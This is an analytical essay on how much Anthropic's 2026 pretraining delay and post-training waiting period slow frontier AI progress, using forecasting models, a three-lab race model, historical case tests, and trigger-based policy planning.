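Anthropic's decisions of 30 November 2026 are a good case to practise on because several people have already tried to estimate their effects. Dario Amodei announced them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

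Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from building stronger models to safety and security work. It had also held back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it will adopt a waiting period after training, during which a new model may not be used to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that this period will last 14 days for each model that advances the frontier.

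Smaller-scale research continues during the pause, and Amodei expects it to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. He still calls six weeks "very substantial" because, he says, American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, six weeks is half of that lead.

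Readers already disagree about what Anthropic would have done without the decision. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the decision delayed nothing. Another thought a fake pause announced this publicly would produce a whistleblower. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could probably settle the matter by looking at its training plans from October.

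### Six weeks or three days

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the decisions through the group's forecasting model. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the six-week delay moves the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The waiting period does more:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
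|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for a law | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. Lifland also generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

A short wait repeated with every model can delay research more than one long pause. Suppose each new model makes research 25% faster than the last. A company without its newest model then works at 80% of the speed it could have reached, so each day of waiting sets it back a fifth of a day. Getting one model six weeks late sets it back about eight days. A 14-day wait for every model sets it back less than three days each time, but 28 days over ten models. A 60-day wait for every model adds up to 120 days over ten models, as long as new models arrive at least 60 days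 apart.

The 25% and the ten models are invented, but the example also shows that the wait delays research more when each new model speeds it up more. If each new model doubled the speed of research, every day of waiting would delay research by half a day, and the ten 14-day waits would delay it by 70 days in total. Amodei describes the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

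In the example, the six-week delay still sets progress back eight days, not two or three. The remaining difference probably comes from catching up, because researchers go on finding improvements while the training run waits, and the run starts with all of them. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, gives this "algorithmic overhang" as a reason to restrict the use of new models rather than their training. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a restriction on training can cause rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly and progress is able to return to where it would have been. A delay of a few weeks, with research still running, comes close to meeting both conditions.

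Amodei and Lifland therefore seem to disagree about more than wording. If a six-week delay ends up as a delay of only 2 to 3 days, the company makes up about 94% of it, which is hard to reconcile with "far from all". They may be measuring different things, since customers could get the next model six weeks late while the capabilities that matter for safety arrive almost on time. Lifland also thinks the model's estimate of the delay is slightly too low. But if he is right that the delay is close to two or three days, the decision slowed the frontier very little and Anthropic didn't sacrifice much of its technical lead.

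Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model themselves. They found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. This confirms that Lifland read the model correctly, but it isn't independent evidence that the model is right. They also point out that in September Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two". The 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about two days for each day of waiting. At that rate, a one-year delay would take a wait of nearly six months. It would probably take longer, because the 14-day wait gains more per day than the 60-day one.

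Cutting computing power for research might work faster. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of each company's computing from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Their example company starts with 64% of its computing going to this research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026), two members of the same project, would ideally combine a cap with a deployment lag, because a cap slows research at once and a lag has more of its effect later.

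### What the estimates leave out

Lifland's estimate of 2 to 3 days covers only the direct effect of the pretraining delay. It leaves out the 100 staff who changed jobs, anything the safety teams achieve in the extra time, and how other companies respond.

If the nearest rival is three months behind and keeps going, no decision by the leading company can delay the frontier by more than three months. A 14-day wait that sets the leader back about four weeks stays within that limit, but if a 60-day wait sets it back about four months, the rival overtakes it after three. One company can therefore adopt a short wait before others do, but a long wait needs to bind them all.

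Amodei argues that a company should go first in adopting responsible practices because others will copy it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". His evidence comes from hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Even if copying is unlikely, it could matter more than the delay itself. Suppose Anthropic's example raises the chance of a law requiring every developer to wait 60 days. Gould and Bostock estimate that such a rule would cause 126 days of delay, so raising its chance by two percentage points would add about 2.5 days of expected delay, as much as the whole direct effect of the pretraining delay. Nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of a law, so we may know least about the largest part of the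 decision's effect.

We can't even be sure that the effect is positive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to lead by example, which gives others a reason to race too. This is a strong objection to the company's overall strategy but a weaker one to the delay, since a company that slows down puts slightly less pressure on its rivals.

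The 14-day wait is easier to defend as practice. Lifland thinks it is worth having partly because it lets a company practise this way of pacing. A company that tries it will learn which tests fit into two weeks and what counts as a new model. In annawang's design, the wait starts when the developer gives an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights. Larsen and Dean also want auditors to verify how companies divide their computing, so that rivals can trust a company that says it is pacing. A voluntary trial could reveal faults in such schemes before a law depends on them.

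China further complicates the third step. Amodei measures the American lead in months. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that computing power is the more important advantage. The United States has about nine times as much of it for AI as China does, and he argues it would keep that advantage if it slowed down. Lifland's group supports slowing down but doubts that America can slow down enough on its own. They think making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead.

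### Three labs and a common rule

The AI Futures Project's model is mostly about how fast research goes. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks why companies choose the speed they do, and what would happen if one or all of them chose a different speed.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines three equal labs in a takeoff period, which begins when AI can do machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing for capability research, devotes another 5% to safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning it.

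Danger comes both from having a powerful model and from training a more powerful one. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers and builds up month by month. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by 64%. Slower development gives researchers more time to learn, but it also prolongs exposure to each dangerous model.

A lab accepts another month of delay if the month removes enough danger. Let H be the hazard added up over the whole period, so that the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For a common rule that sets one share for all three labs, the month has to lower H by the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25%. One of the labs wins the prize whatever the rule, so the prize gives no reason to hurry. For a lab that chooses alone, the hurdle is

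N × discount rate + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The discount rate is multiplied by N because a lab that slows down alone removes only its own part of the danger. With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. A racing lab therefore rejects any month of delay that doesn't remove at least 33 times as much danger as a common rule would require.

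| Who restrains research | Share of computing for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab | 0.06%; rivals choose 35% | 69 months; rivals about 20 | 57% |
| All three, by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| All three, with no limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

If the common rule also made every lab use 25% of its computing for safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. Without a limit on speed, racing labs that had to use 25% for safety would raise their research share to the remaining 75%, and the risk would stay at about 54%.

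If one lab almost stops its research, the risk falls by only 27% as much as it would if all three labs did the same. Most of that reduction comes from the lab's own models becoming less dangerous. If the other two had kept racing at 50%, the risk would still have fallen from 75% to about 61%, so their response accounts for only the last four percentage points. Even this may overstate the effect of one lab's restraint. Gan assumes that each lab causes a third of the danger, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model only the most capable firm causes danger. Under that assumption, with the rivals still at 35%, the risk would fall only to about 71%.

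For a small decision the result is worse. If one lab holds back slightly, its rivals don't respond, because Gan sets the prize at exactly three times the value of the business each lab keeps if it loses. With a larger prize the rivals would slow down a little, and with a smaller one they would speed up.

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed for the whole period, so no lab can slow down, watch what the others do and adjust. The model therefore leaves out changes in rivals' expectations, which are how a first move works where racing and pacing are both stable. This makes it a poor test of Amodei's argument about leading by example, but better evidence about what one lab's restraint achieves when nobody's expectations change.

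One policy in the model slows the labs without directly setting their speed. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all three would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Gan presents this as an ideal case. Real companies publish late and keep some of their research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

### Why halving research barely delays it

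The common rule's research share looks absurdly low, but milder cuts change surprisingly little. If x is the percentage of computing that goes to research, Gan's formula for the takeoff period, in months, comes to

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50 ÷ x))

Halving research from 50% to 25% lengthens the period from 18 months to 22.1. Cutting it to 5% gives about 33 months.

This is because each lab's total computing doubles every six months. A lab that halves its research share has as much research computing six months later as it would have had at the start without the cut, so it can never fall more than six months behind. Because it also gets some research done in those six months, it ends up 4.1 months behind. Each further halving adds at most another six months, so delaying a lab by 51 months requires cutting its research share more than 800-fold.

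The same formula gives a delay of about seven months for Larsen and Dean's 15% cap, compared with their estimate of a year. The two figures cover slightly different periods, so they agree reasonably well.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of AI time horizons. The effect gets bigger every year because growth never returns to its old rate. But the model rules out an explosion in AI progress driven by software alone, so it probably overstates how well slowing the growth of computing would work once AI does most of the research.

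### Where Gan's result breaks down

Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not an estimate of the real risk. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing on research, then sets the strength of the contest for the prize so that 50% is their best choice. The model therefore can't show that labs will race this fast, only what would have to be true if they did.

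The most important input is how quickly safety researchers learn. Gan bases this on another AI Futures Project judgement, that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and assumes that a 12-month pause would do the same. If researchers learned nothing from extra time, slower development would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs. Someone who thinks researchers can learn to control advanced AI only by building it should therefore give the 5.8% very little weight.

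The fit also fails if the full-speed takeoff takes less than about 13 months or if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%. In either case, no strength of contest makes 50% a stable choice. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so estimates for one should be higher, but they might not be above 11.8%.

A common rule can still help even when the model fits poorly. For a nine-month takeoff, Gan keeps the contest at its original strength and finds that labs race at the maximum speed, with a 77% risk, compared with about 10% under a common rule. However, the explanation of why labs would choose exactly 50% no longer holds. The rule's benefit also shrinks if the danger is smaller. When racing carries a 25% risk, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

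### Judging leverage

A decision has leverage if it acts on the feedback and if rivals respond with restraint, whether by choice or because they have to. The size of a decision is a poor guide to its leverage. A six-week delay to an enormous training run sounds larger than a two-week rule about who may use a new model, but the rule applies again each time a new model arrives.

The first step in judging a proposal is therefore to ask whether its effect recurs or grows as AI does more of the research. Moving 100 researchers to safety work, for example, will probably slow capability research less and less as AI takes over the work they left, so the main benefit is the safety work they do. The next step is to find out how far behind the nearest rival is and what that rival would do, because one company acting alone can't delay AI progress by more than its lead.

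By these tests, an official may have the best opportunity to make a difference with a small decision. Amodei proposes letting an agency lengthen the waiting period for every developer. If the ends of Lifland's ranges match up, choosing 90 days instead of 60 would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about another month and a half, roughly 18 times the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay.

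## Checking the method on past decisions

Nobody will know for years how much difference Anthropic's waiting period made. Past decisions allow a quicker check of the method, because one of the two futures being compared has already happened. In many stories, a single choice redirects a technology, but the people who tell these stories know how things turned out, so the stories are less reliable than they sound.

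### Four tests

Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, complain that scholars use the term "critical juncture" too casually, and propose rules for backing it up. They write about political institutions, but their rules can be turned into four tests for a claim that a decision redirected a technology:

1. **A real alternative was open.** The best evidence is an option that the people deciding considered and narrowly rejected, because imagining that they chose it changes the least history.
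2. **The decision was not forced.** If money, law or rivals would have pushed anyone in the same position to the same choice, the pressure explains the outcome better than the choice does.
3. **A known mechanism made the effect last.**
4. **The outcome would not have come about anyway.**

Hitler's appointment as chancellor in January 1933 does well on all four. Capoccia and Kelemen rely on the historian Henry Turner, who found that about a dozen people decided the matter, that the documents show them acting freely, and that a military regime was a realistic alternative. The choices these people made over one month led to a regime that lasted 12 years.

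The fourth test is the hardest to pass, as two steps in the history of European law show. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, in force from 1958, let national courts send questions about European law to the European Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official had suggested it, and the governments that signed the treaty didn't foresee its effect. The court used the steady flow of cases to expand its powers. National judges and litigants kept sending more because they found the court a useful ally at home. In 1963 and 1964 the court made two much more famous rulings, which let citizens rely on European law in national courts and put it above national law. Capoccia and Kelemen count the article as a critical juncture but doubt that the rulings were critical junctures too. The court wanted these powers and had plenty of cases, so it might well have made the same rulings a few years later.

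They also offer a score for how critical a period was:

(P₁ − P₀) ÷ (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ ÷ T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the period, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is how long the period lasted, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. If a month of decisions raises the chance of an outcome from 10% to 60%, and the outcome happens five years later, the score is about 1.36. If an hour of decisions raises the chance from 90% to 95%, six hours before the outcome, the score is about 0.09. Capoccia and Kelemen don't want historians to calculate such scores, since nobody knows the probabilities. The formula is still a useful reminder that the last decision before an outcome often deserves little of the credit.

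### The US Navy and light-water reactors

More than four-fifths of the world's nuclear power reactors use ordinary water, or light water, to carry away heat and slow down neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium more readily, and a material that slows them is called a moderator. Graphite and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, are also moderators. They absorb fewer neutrons than light water does, so reactors that use them can run on natural uranium, whereas light-water reactors need enriched uranium.

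Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light water reactors dominate although many experts considered them inferior. The US Navy had developed them early and intensively for submarines, so they had a head start when a civilian market appeared, and other designs never caught up.

The theory behind this argument comes from the economist Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In his model, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each sale makes the chosen technology better for later buyers, because its makers learn from experience. Suppose a buyer's natural preference is worth $19 million, and each earlier sale adds $2 million to a technology's value. Once A is ten sales ahead, its extra experience is worth $20 million, so even buyers who prefer B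 choose A, and A wins every sale from then on.

Until one side is ten ahead, A's lead goes up or down by one at random. If the lead is d, the chance that A eventually takes the whole market is

(10 + d) ÷ 20

With no lead, type A has a 50% chance of winning the market. A navy that bought five type A reactors before the market opened would raise that to 75%. Until lock-in, a single buyer who picks A instead of B raises A's chance by ten percentage points. After lock-in, one buyer's choice has no effect, and small subsidies stop working too, because the gap in value keeps growing. If experience made each technology worse for later buyers, for example by using up the best dam sites, early sales wouldn't matter and the two technologies would end up sharing the market.

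Arthur calls the order in which buyers arrive a "small event" because an observer can't see it in advance, however important it is. An observer who knew every buyer's preferences could predict that one technology would take the market, but not which one. This suggests that we can sometimes recognise a period when small decisions matter without being able to forecast the result.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that stories of this kind confuse three different claims. The weakest is that an early choice has lasting effects, which is true of almost any investment. A stronger claim is that the choice turned out to be a mistake that nobody could have recognised at the time. The strongest is that people didn't get a better option even though it was feasible and they knew, or could have known, about it. Only this last claim shows that the market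 failed, and Liebowitz and Margolis find no convincing example of it.

They also think Arthur's model leaves out the people who would prevent such mistakes. If someone owns the better technology, it pays them to sell it cheaply to the first customers and recover the money later. Their main example is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax went on sale in April 1975 and faced almost no competition in the American market for two years. VHS arrived in 1977 with longer playing time and was outselling Betamax within months. By mid-1979, VHS was selling more than twice as many recorders as Betamax. Betamax's two-year lead did little to protect it, even though the market had strong network effects.

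Reactors easily pass the first of the four tests. According to What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Development History*, the US Atomic Energy Commission proposed four reactors in 1947, including one for the Navy and a fast reactor, which has no moderator. All four were complete by the early 1950s. Abroad, gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

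The Navy had less choice about using water-cooled reactors in submarines than the government had about using them for civilian power. Submarines need a compact reactor, and the Navy had good reasons to cool it with water. It tried liquid sodium in its second nuclear submarine, had trouble with leaks, and switched that vessel to water too. Compactness hardly matters on land. In 1953 and 1954, the government wanted a civilian power station quickly. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* describes how Admiral Hyman Rickover's team adapted a naval design because that was the fastest way to get one. The plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, was running by the end of 1957. The Cold War created pressure for speed, but the government could have accepted a delay of a few years to try another design.

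The third test also goes well. American companies and their customers gained experience with light-water reactors, and in the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. This is the kind of early discount Liebowitz and Margolis have in mind. But it also shows a weakness in their argument, because the owner of a worse technology can offer discounts too, and may have more money to do so.

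The fourth test is harder. Capoccia and Kelemen usefully suggest looking for another country where the alternative happened. Britain opened a gas-cooled power station in 1956, France also began with gas-cooled reactors, and Canada built heavy-water reactors and still uses them, so other paths were possible. But France switched to light water around 1970, largely because American plants looked cheaper. The Soviet Union also put pressurised water reactors in submarines and then in power stations. Britain's later gas-cooled programme went badly, and its first full-size plant, Dungeness B, took 18 years to produce electricity. Light water might therefore have won without Rickover, although its low cost in 1970 was partly due to how much practice people had already had with it.

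The Navy probably influenced the choice of reactor, but it is much less certain that this left the world with a worse one. Aircraft manufacturers had measured in the 1930s how builders learn from experience, so an observer in 1953 could have seen that the first civilian design would have an advantage. Predicting that it would spread across most of the world would have taken a good deal of luck.

### Withholding the graphite measurements

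In spring 1940 Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Herbert Anderson, physicists at Columbia University, measured more accurately how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, records that by June their group considered graphite and uranium the easiest route to a chain reaction. Szilard wanted to keep the measurement secret. Fermi thought this was absurd, but their senior colleague George Pegram sided with Szilard, and they didn't publish.

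Walther Bothe made his own measurement in Heidelberg, and *Scientists with a secret*, in Physics Today, dates his report to 20 January 1941. His figure for absorption was more than twice Fermi's and, if correct, ruled out a graphite reactor running on natural uranium. The German project used heavy water from Norway instead. Allied saboteurs attacked the supply, and Germany never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. In the usual account, which the Nuclear Museum repeats, Bothe's mistake led the Germans away from graphite. If that account is right, a physicist's decision not to publish Fermi's figure may have kept Hitler from getting the bomb.

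Recent work makes this unlikely. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) argues that the German graphite was too impure to use. It contained more boron, a strong neutron absorber, than any graphite Fermi tested. Both sides also used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, so all their wartime results were less accurate than they believed. According to a summary from the journal publisher EPJ, equally discouraging test results put Fermi off graphite in the same month as Bothe. The discovery of unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania later in 1941 rescued the American effort.

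The claim is weaker on the third and fourth tests. Columbia was free to publish. Szilard had tried to organise secrecy in 1939 and failed because Frédéric Joliot in Paris published anyway. But the effect could last only if the Germans remained ignorant, and later in 1941 another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, showed how to detect boron in carbon. Bothe's number was then no longer the main obstacle for army officials, who had to weigh the cost of purifying graphite against a supply of heavy water they already had.

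The claim that secrecy prevented a German bomb also depends on several more steps. Suppose publication had given a 50% chance that Germany would look for purer graphite, then a 30% chance of finding enough, a 40% chance of building a working reactor with it, and a 5% chance of going from the reactor to a bomb before the war ended. The chance of all four is 0.3%. These figures are invented, but the chance of finishing a bomb in time should probably be low. The historian Mark Walker concluded from the German uranium project's secret reports that a new wonder weapon had little priority while Germany seemed to be winning. By early 1942, when the war was turning, the army needed weapons it could use soon.

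Even so, withholding the measurement was a good decision. Columbia gave up a publication, and avoiding a 0.3% chance of a nuclear-armed Nazi Germany would matter far more than that. Showing that a precaution required little sacrifice and that the danger was serious is enough to defend it, though people often claim instead that it changed history.

Szilard could see in 1940 that the number would help anyone building a reactor. He couldn't have known that Bothe would get it wrong, because Bothe hadn't reported his result yet. So the direction of the effect was predictable, but a neat account of its size was possible only in hindsight.

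### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and called it a "research preview". The release was a small decision by the company's standards. ChatGPT ran on a version of GPT-3.5, and developers had been able to pay for closely related models for months. OpenAI had also already trained the much stronger GPT-4. According to The New York Times, staff had about two weeks to get the chatbot ready, and many of them expected little interest.

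ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its release and, by one widely quoted estimate, 100 million monthly users by January. In December, Google's management declared a "code red". Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January and added a chatbot to its search engine in February. The day before Microsoft's launch, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, with an advertisement that contained a factual error. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value when people noticed the error. This looks very much like the loop in which one company's haste makes the others hurry.

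The first three tests are easy to apply. OpenAI could have waited for GPT-4, as it had planned. Competition pushed it to move sooner, but many companies under the same pressure were still holding back. The effect lasted because users brought in money, which bought computing power, and investors rewarded rivals for joining in.

The difficulty is that something similar was probably months away. Launch dates after November 2022 are poor evidence for this, since ChatGPT itself hurried them along. The earlier record is better:

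- Google had announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, and was testing it inside the company.
- Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it, partly because it feared setting off a race.
- Character.AI opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022.
- OpenAI intended to release GPT-4 in early 2023, together with some chatbots for people to try it on.

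The last item weakens the claim most. If OpenAI had followed its original plan, the public would have seen a better chatbot perhaps three or four months later, and the shock to Google might have been greater.

Even if OpenAI had waited, avoiding a race would have required every other company with the capability to keep waiting too. Character.AI had already moved, and the capability was spreading to more companies every month. Someone could reply that Google and Anthropic were holding back precisely because nobody had gone first. In Granovetter's crowd, a single person with a threshold of 0 starts the riot, and OpenAI may have been that person. This argument would be strong if OpenAI had been the only company willing to move.

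Capoccia and Kelemen describe cases like this one, where a cause builds up slowly until it crosses a threshold. A decision made near the threshold might delay the crossing, but the outcome was becoming more likely all along, so no single moment matters much more than the others. They also insist on specifying what a decision was critical for. The November release was probably critical for OpenAI, which became a household name and gained a lead among consumers. Its main effect on AI development as a whole was to start the race some months earlier.

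An observer on 29 November 2022 could have known that several companies had capable chatbots and that very few members of the public had used one. That was good evidence that a threshold was close. It would have been much harder to predict that ChatGPT's release the next day would be the trigger, and OpenAI's own staff didn't predict it.

### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, four directors on OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. OpenAI was then leading the field, and at the time the decision looked like a much bigger event than the release of a research preview.

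By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. About 500 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and by the end of the day more than 700 of roughly 770 had signed, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

The board could have kept Altman and negotiated, and nobody outside forced it to dismiss him. The decision failed the third test because the feedback, though strong, worked against the board. Each new signature made it riskier for the remaining staff to stay at a company that might soon be empty, so more of them signed. The board could legally dismiss a chief executive, but it did not control the people and computers that made the company valuable.

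Capoccia and Kelemen would still want to keep this case. They criticise researchers who study only the moments that led to change, because a period when change was possible but didn't happen is just as informative. However, their score gives a strange result here, because it compares the end of the crisis with its lowest point. Suppose the chance that Altman would be running OpenAI a year later fell to 20% during the crisis and ended at 95%. The five-day crisis then scores about 3.1, more than twice as much as the example that went from 10% to 60%. To judge what the board's decision changed, we should compare the end with what would have happened if the board had done nothing. In that case, the chance of Altman staying would probably have been about 95% too.

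The reversal was incomplete, because two of the directors who had voted against Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board, and Sutskever lost his seat and left the company the following May. The attempt to restrain the chief executive therefore left fewer people able to do so. If the board had won, much of the staff would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, so removing Altman might have affected OpenAI more than AI development as a whole.

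Much of this was foreseeable on the Friday. It was public knowledge that Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and had rights to its technology, and that employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. Anyone who asked which people had to cooperate for the decision to hold, and what those people stood to lose from it, would have had good reason to doubt that it would last.

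| Decision | Real alternative | Not forced | Lasting mechanism | Would not have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval reactor design for civil power, 1953–54 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Uncertain |
| Withholding graphite measurements, 1940 | Yes | Yes | Weak | Probably fails |
| Releasing ChatGPT, 2022 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Fails, except for timing |
| Removing Sam Altman, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Fails | No lasting removal to test |

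### Why small causes look larger afterwards

None of these famous decisions clearly passes all four tests. People remember them as turning points partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that what happened was more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Those who didn't know how it ended gave a British victory about a 34% chance on average. Fischhoff told others that the British had won and asked what chance they would have given without knowing this, and their average was 57%.

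Hindsight bias can make a decision look either more or less important. Suppose a decision raised the chance of some outcome from 20% to 40%. If knowing the outcome leads us to remember the 40% as 70%, the decision seems to have added 50 percentage points instead of 20. This happens when a story starts with the decision and each later step seems to follow naturally. But if we also remember the 20% as 60%, the outcome looks likely even without the decision, which seems to have added only ten points. Capoccia and Kelemen worry more about this second mistake, because historians who explain everything by large forces tend to make it. Stories about technology seem more prone to exaggerating a decision's importance.

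The choice of cases makes the problem worse. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 bold decisions redirect a technology, and that 5% of the other 980, or 49, happen to come just before a large change that had other causes. Writers will find 69 decisions that came just before a large change, and nobody will write about the remaining 931. A reader who believes that the decision caused the change in all 69 cases will be wrong about 49 of them, even if every fact in every story is correct.

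People also keep believing a good story when the evidence for it is weak. The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly keeps typists from using a much faster layout. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed this history in 1990, and five years later they complained that economists were still building theories on the story. Many people also remember Betamax as having the better picture, but in four magazine comparisons, VHS won two, Betamax won one, and one was a draw.

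The remedy is to look for decisions of the same kind that had no famous result. Capoccia did this in earlier work on Europe between the wars, studying democracies that survived a crisis as well as those that collapsed. For ChatGPT, the comparison would be with other language models that companies opened to the public in the second half of 2022. Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 in August, and Character.AI followed in September. In November, Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and withdrew it after three days. Someone who predicted that each of these three launches and ChatGPT's would start a race would have been right once in four attempts.

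A search like this should also include dull decisions. The evidence that Article 177 redirected its institution is stronger than the evidence that any of these four decisions redirected a technology, yet hardly anyone noticed Article 177 at the time. The equivalent in AI might be a clause in a computing contract or a default setting in a training system, which wouldn't appear on a list drawn from headlines.

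## Fixing the response before the threshold is reached

People can also deliberately write dull clauses that settle in advance what will happen if a threshold comes near. A government or company that waits to choose its response until everyone agrees the threshold is close will probably choose too late.

### Too early to prove, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In the 1900s, for example, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

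The dilemma is worse when AI research speeds itself up, because the evidence improves only as the time to act on it runs out. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare their responses now and activate them as evidence comes in.

People agree more readily to prepare a response than to use it. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, on the blog thezvi, points out that the letter doesn't yet call for a slowdown. This let people sign even if they thought a slowdown would be premature. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and about 10% of Anthropic's staff and 3% of OpenAI's signed it.

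### Setting the trigger early enough

Flood planners face a similar problem, because nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. Many use adaptive pathways, plans that list the possible next steps and the conditions for starting each one. They call each indicator they track a signpost, and the value that starts the next step a trigger. England's Environment Agency tracks ten indicators for the Thames Estuary, including sea level and the condition of the flood defences. It plans to choose by 2040 how to upgrade or replace the Thames Barrier, so that the work is finished by 2070.

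The trigger has to come early enough to leave time to measure, decide and act before the threshold is reached. Suppose a flood barrier stops giving enough protection once the sea has risen 60 cm, and a new one takes 25 years to build. Building has to start when the sea has risen 35 cm if it rises 1 cm a year, or 22.5 cm if it rises 1.5 cm a year.

For a quantity that doubles at regular intervals, the trigger is

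threshold ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the loop in which AI improves AI research becomes self-sustaining at a gain of 1. An evaluator needs three months to measure the gain, an agency needs two months to decide, and companies need four months to comply. The full response takes nine months, so if the gain doubles every year, the agency has to act on a reading of 0.59. The table compares this response with a faster and a slower one.

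| Response | Time needed | Trigger if the gain doubles yearly | Trigger if it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency uses existing powers and figures it already receives | 3 months | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Agency has to measure first, and companies have to adapt | 9 months | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Congress has to pass a law, and an agency has to write the rules | 4 years | 0.06 | 0.004 |

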